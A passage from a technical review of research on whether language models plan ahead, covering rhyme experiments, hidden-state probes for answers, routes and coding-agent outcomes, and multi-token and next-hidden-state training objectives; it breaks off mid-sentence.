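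*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the newline more thoroughly in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models wrote the last line of a four-line poem after a strong, brief injection of a feature for a rhyme word at the newline before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected "around" and still rhymes with the original poem.

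Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, which might favour features that act immediately over features that represent plans. A second experiment, which did not use features, took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word before the newline. It replaced the newline's entire state in Gemma 2 2B with the state from the other poem. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The two newline states differed measurably, so they carried information about the preceding word, but the model did not detectably use it to choose the rhyme.

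The model rhymed as intended in only about three lines out of ten. This limits how many rhymes could have switched, but an effect near the 70% reported for Haiku would have been obvious. Jacopin describes a plan at the newline as "not recovered" rather than refuted, which is right because the result concerns small models and neither experiment rules out an effect on one or two lines in a hundred.

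Jacopin's controls also matter for interpreting steering experiments. With prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word, steering worked almost exclusively at the final token, and random directions also had their largest effects there. Steering may therefore work best where the route to the output is most direct, rather than where the model chooses the rhyme. A direct route to the output can't easily explain the result for Haiku, where steering worked several tokens before the rhyme and failed at positions closer to it.

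### Whether the line leads to its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen examined how Qwen-3 models finish 985 couplets. They found little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line break make the model attend to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward. Amplifying these features early in the line made the rhyme arrive more than two words too soon. When the features were suppressed, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. The rhyme sound stays in the attention cache until the model uses it, so a probe in the middle of the second line could easily miss it.

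To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the sound at the end of the first line and amplified the features for another couplet's rhyme sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without the intervention, the largest model succeeds about 60% of the time. This counts as forward planning by their definition, but the features represent the sound of a word already in the text, so the intervention seems closer to changing the rhyme constraint than to changing a plan.

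To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering. The model then completed each line with steering towards the new rhyme still on. If the steered line had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after it, but it was about equally likely to do so after either line. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the larger models show no strong backward planning in couplets, although the results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models lean slightly in that direction.

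Maar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They removed the last word from a finished second line and had the model complete it again without seeing the first line. If the remaining words led up to the rhyme, the model should return to that rhyme more often than chance. This happened in all 23 models. The models returned to the new rhyme in steered lines about as often as they returned to the original rhyme in ordinary lines. For example, when Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B from "sing" towards words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light", and "golden" makes "light" easy to guess.

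The two results may be compatible, since both fit models that prepare for a rhyme over the last few words and seldom over a whole line. The second line can be completed without the first because of a single helpful word just before the rhyme, so a successful completion doesn't show that the whole line was built around its ending. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the steering effect in the examples studied. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the next word only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen's test may miss modest preparation, because steering that is still on can force the new rhyme after almost any words.

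Some of the circuits in Qwen-3 14B support the same conclusion. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model had written "in the". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while the models continued children's stories, which did not need to rhyme. The models often produced the corresponding word, and larger ones more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text to fit it.

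Hanna and Ameisen suggest that preparing for a later word is hard to learn because each kind of preparation needs its own mechanism, and that teacher forcing weakens the incentive by supplying "an" even when the model fails to predict it. Models that train on their own outputs have to continue from a wrong article, which might push them to plan more. The evidence on further training is mixed. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, scored higher than their base versions on the rhyme measures of Maar and colleagues. In the programming tasks, the base version of Gemma-2-2B matched the tuned one where improvisation was enough and did worse where the tuned model planned. But the base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the tuned ones on "a" and "an".

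## How far ahead hidden states reach, and what is left to generated text

In the couplets, the rhyme word was a single token about eight tokens ahead. An answer, a route across a map or a computer program has many parts, and a model could work out some of them before it starts writing and the rest as it reaches them. Several groups have tried to read these longer plans from hidden states. One group compared the states before and after the model reasoned in writing, the most direct test so far of whether planning moves into the generated text.

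### Properties of an answer before its first word

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states from which a model produces the first token of its answer. The probes had to predict six properties of the answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- the animal that a story continuation introduces
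- the option the model picks in a multiple-choice question, when it has to explain first
- whether the option it picks is correct
- whether its verdict on a statement matches the facts

They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The probes, small networks with one hidden layer, beat random guessing on the last four properties, where guessing would be right between 20% and 50% of the time. For length and number of steps, the table gives the range of rank correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

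| Property | Models | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Tuned | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Length | Base | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Number of steps | Tuned | 0.67 to 0.82 | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Number of steps | Base | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.66 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that models need fine-tuning to plan the structure of an answer. That fits the results for length, but the base models did about as well as the tuned ones on the number of steps.

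A person could also estimate both properties from the question. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a date. A probe that detects the kind of question would therefore do well even if the model had not planned any of its answer. Ruling this out requires comparing the probe with a predictor given only the prompt, which is a much stronger baseline than random guessing. The lower correlations on a second dataset suggest that the probes relied partly on cues specific to the first.

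The multiple-choice result is better evidence of completed computation. The letter of the right option is arbitrary, so a probe can't infer it from the question's topic, and probes with about 32 hidden units did as well as larger ones. A network that small can hardly have the common sense to answer the questions itself, so it probably reads an answer the model has already found. The questions were often easy. In one, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a desert and "populated areas". A model can answer that in one forward pass, and the explanation it then writes may have no influence on its choice.

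The evidence for the animals suggests the opposite. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the probed states in the same kind of story task, the models usually kept the original animal.

Dong and colleagues also pooled hidden states from before the first word with states from partly written answers, which they cut off several tokens before the revealing word or the end. For maths problems, the probe had to predict the number of steps remaining, so it could gain accuracy by recognising that a solution was nearly finished. The correlations may therefore overstate what a model has worked out before it writes anything.

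Dong and colleagues then tracked two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, through the response. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a global outline, followed by local writing and then a final phase in which the context makes the outcome clear. But the probes were trained on states from the start and on others that were often close to the word that revealed the property, so they may simply have been less accurate on states from the middle. An outline formed at the start would also remain available in the attention cache.

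Models could not put most of this information into words. When Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their answer or name the animal in advance, the base models did about as well as chance or worse, and the tuned models only slightly better. Within each model family, larger models gave better probe results, but this pattern did not hold across families.

### Measuring the horizon with discrete codes

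Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's processing of the prompt has in common with its later decisions. To avoid relying on a probe, they used mutual information. Estimates of it are unreliable for vectors with thousands of dimensions, so they compressed the states first:

1. They collected all the hidden states of a prompt except those of the last layer. Separately, they collected the final hidden state at each generated token, which determines the model's choice of the next one.
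2. They trained a network to compress each collection into a single entry from a finite list of codes, from which a second network had to reconstruct the states as well as it could.
3. They counted how often each prompt code $a$ occurred together with each decision code $b$, and computed

$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

4. They divided each value by the largest one in the same experiment, so only comparisons within an experiment mean anything.

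Researchers trained small transformers, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 model, on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models continued sentences from a formal grammar. The models' encoding of the prompt had most in common with the decision about the next token, and ten tokens later this overlap had dropped to about a fifth.

In the second task, the models had to find a route between a fixed start and a fixed goal in a graph given as a shuffled list of edges. Here the information did not fade steadily. On routes with two nodes between start and goal, the prompt code shared more information with the choice of the second node than with the choice of the first. This would fit a search backward from the goal, like the one the path-star task requires, though Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also suggest that the last step is simply less uncertain. On routes with four nodes in between,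 the shared information stayed comparatively high throughout. Training on several future tokens changed the horizon only slightly.

These horizons partly reflect the tasks. A model that copies eight random bits from its prompt one at a time does no planning, but its prompt states would still share information with all eight later decisions, because the prompt determines them. In the path-finding task, too, the graph in the prompt limits the choice of every node on the route. In the grammar, many continuations are valid, and later tokens depend largely on the ones just before them. The measure therefore shows how long the prompt stays relevant, and only indirectly how much the model has planned. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

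The short codes lose most of what the full states contain. They keep roughly the most prominent differences between prompts, so a high value means that those differences are also relevant to a later decision.

### Routes the model did not take

A second experiment separates storage from computation better. Each graph had two correct routes to the goal and one decoy, which shared only the fixed nodes. For the cases that a model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much the prompt code revealed about the correct route the model did not write with how much it revealed about the decoy. The prompt contains the edges of both, so if the states merely stored the graph, the ratio between the two values should be close to one.

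For next-token models, the ratio was 7.60 on the shorter routes, where accuracy was 92%, and 1.45 on the longer ones, where accuracy was 60%. So, at least on short routes, the small models represented the unused correct route more prominently than the decoy before writing the first node. They had apparently begun to compute which routes reach the goal but had not narrowed these down to the one they were about to write.

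Sion's probes, by contrast, could not identify where an unchosen path led. The two results do not conflict. Sion tested for the correct continuation in individual cases, using a general language model, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a statistical tendency, averaged over many graphs, in models trained only on this task. Neither experiment shows whether a model uses information about the alternatives.

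Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied which parts of the prompt's processing matter most for the next decisions on ordinary web text. The states of the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens were the most informative about those decisions. Earlier parts of the prompt were also informative, but less so the further back they were.

### A route before and after written reasoning

The models in these experiments wrote their routes without reasoning first. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it acts. The model received a complete grid, with one token per square, showing walls, its own position and a goal. It moved up, down, left or right, one step at a time, and reasoned again before each move.

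Arghal and colleagues recorded hidden states at three token positions just before the model began to reason, and again just before it gave its first move. They tried to decode the model's next ten moves from each set. Their decoder was a small transformer that predicted all ten moves at once. A decoder that predicted them one after another could use its own earlier predictions to continue a path sensibly, so its success would be weaker evidence of what the model's states contained.

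They trained the decoder on 3,000 runs, tested it on 300 others, and counted how often it predicted all of the first $N$ moves correctly. Random guessing among four directions succeeds with probability $0.25^N$. The table shows results for a two-layer decoder, which performed best overall.

| First $N$ moves all correct | Random guessing | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 41.5% | 66.5% |
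| 5 | 0.1% | 7.3% | lower than before |
| 6 | 0.02% | 5.0% | lower than before |
| 7 | 0.006% | 3.8% | lower than before |

The decoder did better on sequences of up to four moves when it used hidden states from after reasoning, and on longer sequences when it used states from before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts the information in the hidden states from the longer route towards the next move.

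The improvement on the first move supports the idea that the model settles on that move during written reasoning, but the size of the improvement depends on the decoder. With a one-layer decoder, accuracy rose only from 45.5% to 50.6%. Before reasoning, this decoder was slightly more accurate on the first move than the two-layer one.

The evidence for a longer plan before reasoning is weaker, even though 7.3% is about 75 times the rate for guessing. Moves on a grid are not independent, because a route often continues in the same direction. Suppose a decoder could read only the first move, with 41.5% accuracy, and repeated it. If routes went straight on 65% of the time, it would get the first five moves right in $0.415\times0.65^4\approx7.4\%$ of cases. Information about the general direction could therefore explain the whole result. The advantage over the later states also rests on only 22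 of 300 runs.

The states before reasoning did contain such a sense of direction. A separate probe that predicted what each square of the grid contained was right for about 75% of squares before reasoning and 60% after it. Before reasoning, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was much less reliable about walls. On a medium-sized grid, a linear probe reached only 39% accuracy, compared with 76% for the nonlinear one, so either the model stores the map in a nonlinear form or the larger probe computes part of the map itself.

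After reasoning, the model assigned almost all its output probability to one next move, but the decoder still got that move wrong a third of the time. The decoder may have had too few training examples. Or the three states it was given may not yet have contained the move, because the model can look it up in its written reasoning when it needs to output it. Similarly, if the reasoning contains a complete route, the state before the first move does not have to hold the later moves.

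Even a perfect reading of the first plan would not predict every move, because the model reasoned again before each one and sampled its output with some randomness. Patching the hidden states affected the model's choice only when Arghal and colleagues patched all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Patching a single layer at the kind of position they had probed had no effect.

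The written reasoning appears to determine at least the immediate move, while the hidden states before it contain an approximate map and perhaps a direction. It is unclear whether the model has a detailed route at either stage. A decoder given only the approximate positions of the model and the goal would be a more informative baseline.

### Twenty-five steps ahead in a program

Coding agents are language models that write over much longer periods, reading files, editing code and running tests over dozens of steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded hidden states from 22,714 such runs on real software projects, using two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. They trained linear probes to predict whether the current program parsed, passed all its tests, failed fewer tests than at the start, or failed tests it had previously passed.

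Accuracy here is measured as AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. The best probes predicted whether the current program passed all tests with an AUC of 0.83 on Qwen and 0.73 on Laguna. The signal was strongest in the middle layers. Probes trained on one of the two sets of tasks lost only some of their accuracy when tested on the other.

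Other probes had to predict what the same properties of the program would be several steps later. The table shows approximate results for Laguna on predicting whether the program would pass all tests.

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs they have not written yet, up to roughly 25 steps ahead, and call this reach the latent programming horizon.

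Task difficulty could explain part of this result. If a hidden state reflects how hard a task looks, a probe can learn that easy tasks tend to end in working code, without any information about the edits to come. Silva and colleagues put all runs of a task on the same side of the split between training and test data, which stops a probe from memorising individual tasks but not from detecting that a new task looks easy. Their other control, training on shuffled labels, doesn't rule out this explanation either, because shuffling removes every relation between states and outcomes, including any due to difficulty. They cite earlier work in which a probe predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly.

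Difficulty alone would give about the same accuracy at every distance, but the measured accuracy falls steeply at first. The current state of the code can explain that fall. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run contains only two edits, so the program is often unchanged twenty-five steps later. A probe that reads the current state will therefore often predict the later label correctly, but its accuracy will decline as edits make that information out of date. A probe that combined the current state with apparent difficulty would produce the curve that Silva and colleagues found, with a fall followed by a plateau above chance.

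The figures for the current program have a similar weakness. The tasks begin with failing tests, so every state before the first edit counts as incorrect. A probe can therefore gain accuracy by detecting whether the agent has started editing, which is easier than determining whether the code is correct.

The existing data would allow stricter tests. Silva and colleagues attempted up to ten runs of each task, so they could hold difficulty constant by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. They could also test only cases in which the label changes between the present and the predicted step. Until someone runs such tests, the 25-step horizon is evidence that models hold information about how a task is likely to go, but not that they have worked out the edits. Even perfect predictions would cover only one yes-or-no property of the program, not its contents.

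### Steps the model holds and steps it writes down

Probing experiments leave open whether a model uses what the probe finds. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, and then changes them. The method estimates how a small change to a state $h_{\ell,t}$ affects the final hidden states at the same and later positions, and averages this over about a thousand texts:

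$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Normalising $J_\ell h_{\ell,t}$ and multiplying it by the model's output matrix gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

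The same method shows a longer calculation in progress. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 came in the final layers. The model therefore carried out three dependent steps in one forward pass without writing out the intermediate results.

Unlike the probes on answers, routes and programs, these results show completed computation that affects the output. But the answer was the next token, so the model could not defer the work. In a rhyming couplet from the same paper, the model looked further ahead. "Fight" was already on the list at the start of the second line, and replacing it with "light" at every position changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

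The space for such unspoken content seems small. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were prominent at any one comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. Models could hold two concepts at once when told to, but had difficulty holding a concept while doing multi-step arithmetic. This limit applies only to content the method can detect, mostly single-token words. The corresponding directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states, so a model might still store a long route in some other form.

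With the ten most active word directions removed at each position, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer factual multiple-choice questions, but at the strongest setting it lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. On school maths problems, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps taking over work that the hidden states would otherwise do. This is better evidence than the grid experiment that computation moves into text, because it comes from an intervention on the model rather than from a decoder.

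### What appears early and what appears in the text

Before a model begins its answer, researchers can read mostly two kinds of information from its hidden states. One is coarse and follows closely from the prompt, such as the likely length of the answer, the chance of success or the rough direction of a goal. The other is the result of a computation short enough for one forward pass, such as the answer to an easy multiple-choice question. In small models trained to find routes, researchers can also read some of the search itself, probably because the choice of the first node already depends on it.

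One forward pass has limited depth, which is a reason to expect the intermediate results of long calculations to appear only as the model writes. For exact later moves and the contents of later edits, the evidence is mainly that decoders have not reliably found them in early hidden states, and these decoders also miss information the model certainly has. That evidence fits deferral, but it also fits detailed plans in a form nobody can yet read.

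## Training a model to predict several tokens at once

Next-token training leaves the final hidden state free to ignore everything after the next token. Multi-token prediction takes away some of that freedom by adding $K$ output modules, called heads, which predict later tokens from the same position as the usual next-token output. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, writes the loss as

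$$L=L_{\text{next}}+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L^{(k)},\qquad L^{(k)}=-\sum_t\log p^{(k)}_t(x_{t+k+1})$$

Here $p^{(k)}_t$ is the distribution that head $k$ gives at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra predictions. DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3, Kimi K3 and many other recent models are trained this way, partly to speed up generation, since the heads can draft several tokens that the ordinary output then checks in a single pass. Developers can also drop the extra heads after training and generate one token at a time. Any improvement in the model's answers must then come from changed weights and hidden states, because the model does no extra computation during generation.

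### What one position now has to hold

In the task of copying eight random bits, next-token training does not require the final state at the separator to contain any of the bits. With three extra heads, that state has to supply the first three copied bits, and with eight, all of them. A correct next-token distribution is no longer enough to minimise the loss at that position, so the argument for deferral fails at its second step. Errors on later tokens now reach the final hidden state directly, which they never do in next-token training.

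Strictly, this holds only if a head reads nothing except that one state. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs from Meta, one with a full transformer layer in each head and one with linear heads. Linear heads meet the condition, but a head with its own attention could fetch the bits from earlier positions even if the separator's final state were blank.

Even with linear heads, a model can minimize the loss without its final state at each position encoding tokens beyond the furthest one the heads predict. For example, a model with three extra heads can leave the last five bits out of the separator's final state without increasing the loss.

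### Heads that do not have to agree

*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual loss assumes the future tokens are independent of one another once the hidden state is known. *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* (2025) uses the names of poker hands to show the problem. Suppose the next two words are either "high card" or "full house", with equal probability. One head correctly splits its probability between "high" and "full", and the other between "card" and "house". Sampling from each head separately gives "high house" or "full card" half the time.

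The hidden state can therefore encode the right probabilities for each later position without encoding any particular continuation. At the newline of the carrot couplet, the hidden state of a perfect multi-token model would not need to encode a choice between "rabbit" and "habit", or which words would lead up to each ending.

The mismatch rarely shows in the output, because models generate or check the text with their ordinary next-token output. Making the parallel predictions themselves consistent is harder. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) draws the random numbers for sampling in advance and gives each prediction the numbers for the tokens before it. Together with the context, those numbers determine the earlier tokens, so the predictions fit one another. Another option is to show each head the correct tokens in between, but the head can then rely on those tokens and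 make little use of the hidden state. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) limits this by passing the tokens' information through a small module, so the hidden state remains the main source of information.

### Later tokens become easier to read, at a price

Czinczoll and colleagues trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with different objectives and fitted linear probes to their final hidden states. Multi-token training generally made tokens beyond the next one easier to decode from those states but worsened next-token prediction. The average score on 22 general benchmarks fell from 40.4 for the next-token model to 39.3 with Meta's transformer heads and 35.8 with DeepSeek's design.

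The result was different on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained on next-token prediction solved 46.4% of the problems with new targets, while those using Meta's design solved 58.1% with the longest horizon tested. The multi-token models had trained on 12% to 21% more text, but this is probably not the main reason for the gap. LightMTP, which predicts the model's own later hidden states and adds at most 1% more parameters, solved about 56%.

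Teoh offers a partial explanation for why multi-token training can make next-token prediction worse. The gradient at each extra head splits exactly into two parts. The first pulls the head towards the distribution the model later predicts for the same token, after reading the tokens in between. The second is the gap between that later prediction and the token that actually occurred, and much of it is noise, because the text could have continued differently. Removing the noisy part from the signal to the heads and the shared layers improved next-token prediction over standard multi-token training at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. So at least some of the harm seems to come from a noisy training signal and not from a lack of room in the hidden state.

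Probes can also read later tokens from models that were not trained to predict several tokens at once. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version trained further with next-token losses at shallow layers. Linear probes for the next three tokens supported the idea that these losses also add information about later tokens to the intermediate states. A better probe result is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to plan.

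### Learning to search backwards

Huang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the extra predictions could teach a model to plan. They analyse a path-star graph with two arms of two edges each. The prompt might list the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, then the goal 0 and the start 3. The model has to name the node between 3 and 0, which is 6.

Their simplified transformer has two attention layers and can solve the task as follows:

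1. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it. The last position, which holds the start, receives the goal 0. The 0 in the edge list receives 6, the other end of its edge.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the 0 in the edge list and reads the 6 stored there.

With next-token training, the model has to learn both steps from a single signal. At the start of training, the second layer averages over all positions equally. The token just before the last position is the goal, so it is never the correct answer. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient then pushes the first layer away from copying the previous token, even though the layer needs to learn to do this.

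Adding a head that predicts the token after next changes this. That token is the goal, so the head predicts it correctly if the first layer copies the previous token. In the simplified model, this head reads the first layer directly, so the untrained second layer can't distort its training signal. Once the first layer has learned to copy, the second layer only has to learn to match nodes.

The proof relies on a convenient prompt order and on training the layers one after the other. It also relies on a head that reads the first layer, whereas heads in ordinary models read the last. Huang and colleagues chose this restriction because small trained models had developed a similar structure. The extra target in this example requires no foresight, since the goal is already in the prompt. It helps because it is an easy task that shares a step with the hard one. Frydenlund similarly explains why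 easier versions of the search make the puzzle learnable.

Experiments with a standard eight-layer transformer gave results consistent with the proof. On graphs with five arms, a model trained to predict only the next token was 97% accurate on the training examples but only 20% accurate on new ones, and it attended mainly to the start node. A model trained to predict three tokens at once got every new graph right and attended mainly to the goal node, in layers 3 and 4. These attention patterns match the mechanism in the proof, but they don't establish that the attention produces the answer.

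Huang and colleagues also tested trees that branch at every step, where the previous node no longer determines the next one. Next-token training now improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so its benefit goes beyond removing a shortcut. The size of the benefit varies greatly between tasks. In a logic puzzle with seven variables and 45 clauses, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when the model learned to predict seven tokens, while on Countdown it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. All the models wrote their answers with the next-token head alone, so these gains come from changes inside the model during training, not from extra computation during generation.

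### Histories that merge too soon

Training a model to predict several tokens at once can also make it confuse situations that it should distinguish. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, argue that this training makes the model's representations of two histories more similar if the same token appears several steps after both, even when their next tokens differ. This is desirable if the whole futures are the same, because a belief state would also treat such histories alike, but two futures can share one token and still differ elsewhere.

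The smallest example has two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. A linear model trained to predict one step ahead learns only the transitions in these routes. When it is also trained to predict two steps ahead, it strengthens A→D, which never occurs in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so moving from A to either one reduces the error in predicting E.

Zhong and colleagues then trained six-layer transformers to find routes in two 100-node graphs, one random and one resembling a street network. On the random graph, predicting four tokens at once raised the average similarity between hidden states with the same goal and the same next position from 0.29 to 0.44. They interpret this as histories merging into a shared belief state. But the similarity between states with the same goal and *different* next positions rose even more, from 0.11 to 0.30. On the street network, that similarity rose only slightly,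 from 0.09 to 0.12.

In the cases selected to measure the harm, an illegal move and a legal one lead to the same later token. The probability of the illegal move rose from 0.003% to 0.010% on the random graph and from 0.002% to 0.013% on the street network. These probabilities are tiny, but each is for a single illegal move. The total probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5% on the random graph. If those totals held at every step of a 20-step route, sampling would produce a fully legal route about 74% of the time instead of 90%.

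They also trained larger models on shortest routes through Manhattan's streets.

| Measure | Next token only | Four tokens | Eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes to the goal | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Current position read by a linear probe | 92.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Similarity of states with the same position and goal | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predicted differences between situations that match the map | 35.7% | 29.8% | 29.3% |
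| Valid routes after occasional forced detours | 69.2% | 70.8% | 71.6% |

In these experiments, the models became better at recognising the same situation but worse at telling different ones apart. Merging different situations seems to have done little harm on this task, since the models' routes were no worse and they handled detours slightly better.

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues train each multi-step prediction to match the hidden state that the model later computes after reading the tokens in between. That state reflects the steps actually taken. With four tokens, this cut the probability of the illegal moves by almost 40% on both graphs. It did not restore the model's ability to tell situations apart in Manhattan with eight tokens, where the figure was 28.5%.

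### Predicting from both ends

The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues removes the fixed horizon. A forward encoder turns the beginning of a text into a vector $F(x_{1:t})$, and a backward encoder turns an ending into $B(x_{t+k:T})$. One head uses both vectors to predict the token after the beginning, and another uses them to predict the token before the ending. The training loss is the sum of the two heads' losses over many choices of where the beginning stops and the ending starts.

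With an empty ending, the backward-looking head has to predict the last token of the text from $F(x_{1:t})$ alone. It then has to predict each earlier token from the same vector and the tokens after it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the entire remaining text, so the forward vector must support one coherent continuation, not just separate odds for each position. An ordinary decoder with the ending in its prompt would have the same information, but attention could look it up piece by piece, and nothing would force the model to gather it in one vector.

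### Drafting from the cache

*SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) trains the last two of a model's 28 layers to draft up to ten tokens on their own. These layers receive only the plain input embeddings for the most recent tokens, but they can read the keys and values that the full model has cached for all earlier ones. Two layers can compute little by themselves, so the loss directly encourages pre-caching, in which the model prepares information at earlier positions that will be needed at later ones.

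Lin and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen3-1.7B. They fine-tuned one copy on school maths problems in the ordinary way and another with the drafting loss, using blocks of four tokens. They fitted linear probes to the states after layer 26, one for each of the next five tokens. The probes predicted distant tokens better from the model trained with the drafting loss, in two runs with different random seeds. Tests on programming and science questions gave similar results.

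In the main experiments, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.1% on maths, from 66.5% to 68.8% on programming and from 93.2% to 95.5% on science. The full model checks every drafted token, so extra computation at generation can't explain these gains. Lin and colleagues attribute them to states that hold information about tokens further ahead, but the evidence for this is weak. When they doubled the weight of the drafting loss, maths accuracy fell to 55.1%, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

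### Computing ahead before committing to a token

The latent lookahead method in *Thinking into the Future* adds computation during generation. At a chosen position, before writing the next token, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were a token and repeats this $\tau$ times. Training teaches the model to predict the next $\tau$ tokens from the resulting states. These states can attend to one another in both directions, so the state for a later token can change the state for an earlier one.

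A two-layer model solved 93.5% of 4×4 Sudokus with this method and 78.0% with next-token training. On 9×9 Sudokus, the figures were 35.5% and 12.5%. On mazes, the gain was from 18.5% to 21.5%, or only about six of 200 test cases.

Several controls help separate the effect of extra computation from that of training on later tokens. Adding the same number of blank "pause" tokens raised accuracy on small Sudokus to 86.0% but did not improve it on full ones. Blank tokens allow more parallel work, whereas the fed-back states also allow a longer chain of steps. A version that used the same feedback but applied a loss only to the last state still outperformed next-token training, so the extra computation helps by itself. Ordinary multi-token heads, which add no computation at generation, stopped improving as the horizon grew, while the full method kept improving. The improvement therefore comes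 from both adding steps and training each one on a later token. Depth alone was not a substitute, since a 32-layer next-token model solved only 80.0% of the small Sudokus.

The gains almost disappeared when Noci and colleagues added the method to pretrained models during fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved from 46.3% to 47.0% at best on school maths problems and did not improve on Sudoku, and the results for OLMo-2-1B were mixed. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead implicitly. Fine-tuning may also have been too short to teach the models to use a kind of input they had never seen in pretraining.

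## Training a model to predict its own next hidden state

Multi-token prediction covers only a fixed number of future tokens, so a final hidden state can still omit information about anything later. Teoh and colleagues instead train the model to predict its own next final hidden state. That state must in turn help predict the one after it, so even predicting one step ahead can, in principle, make each state carry information about the entire rest of the text.

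### The dynamics model and the three losses

Their method, NextLat, adds a small network called a dynamics model to an ordinary transformer during training. It has three layers and no attention. It takes the final hidden state $h_t$ and the embedding of the next token $x_{t+1}$, and predicts the next state by computing a change to the current one:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=h_t+f_\psi(h_t,x_{t+1})$$

Each training step then works as follows:

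1. The transformer processes the text as usual and computes the ordinary next-token loss.
2. The dynamics model predicts each next state from the current state and the correct next token. If the horizon $d$ is greater than one, it continues from its own prediction and the following correct token until it has made $d$ predictions.
3. A regression loss, $L_h$, measures the distance between the predicted states and the states the transformer actually computed.
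4. The output layer turns each predicted state and each actual state into a distribution over the following token. A third loss, $L_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the two distributions differ.

The total is a weighted sum:

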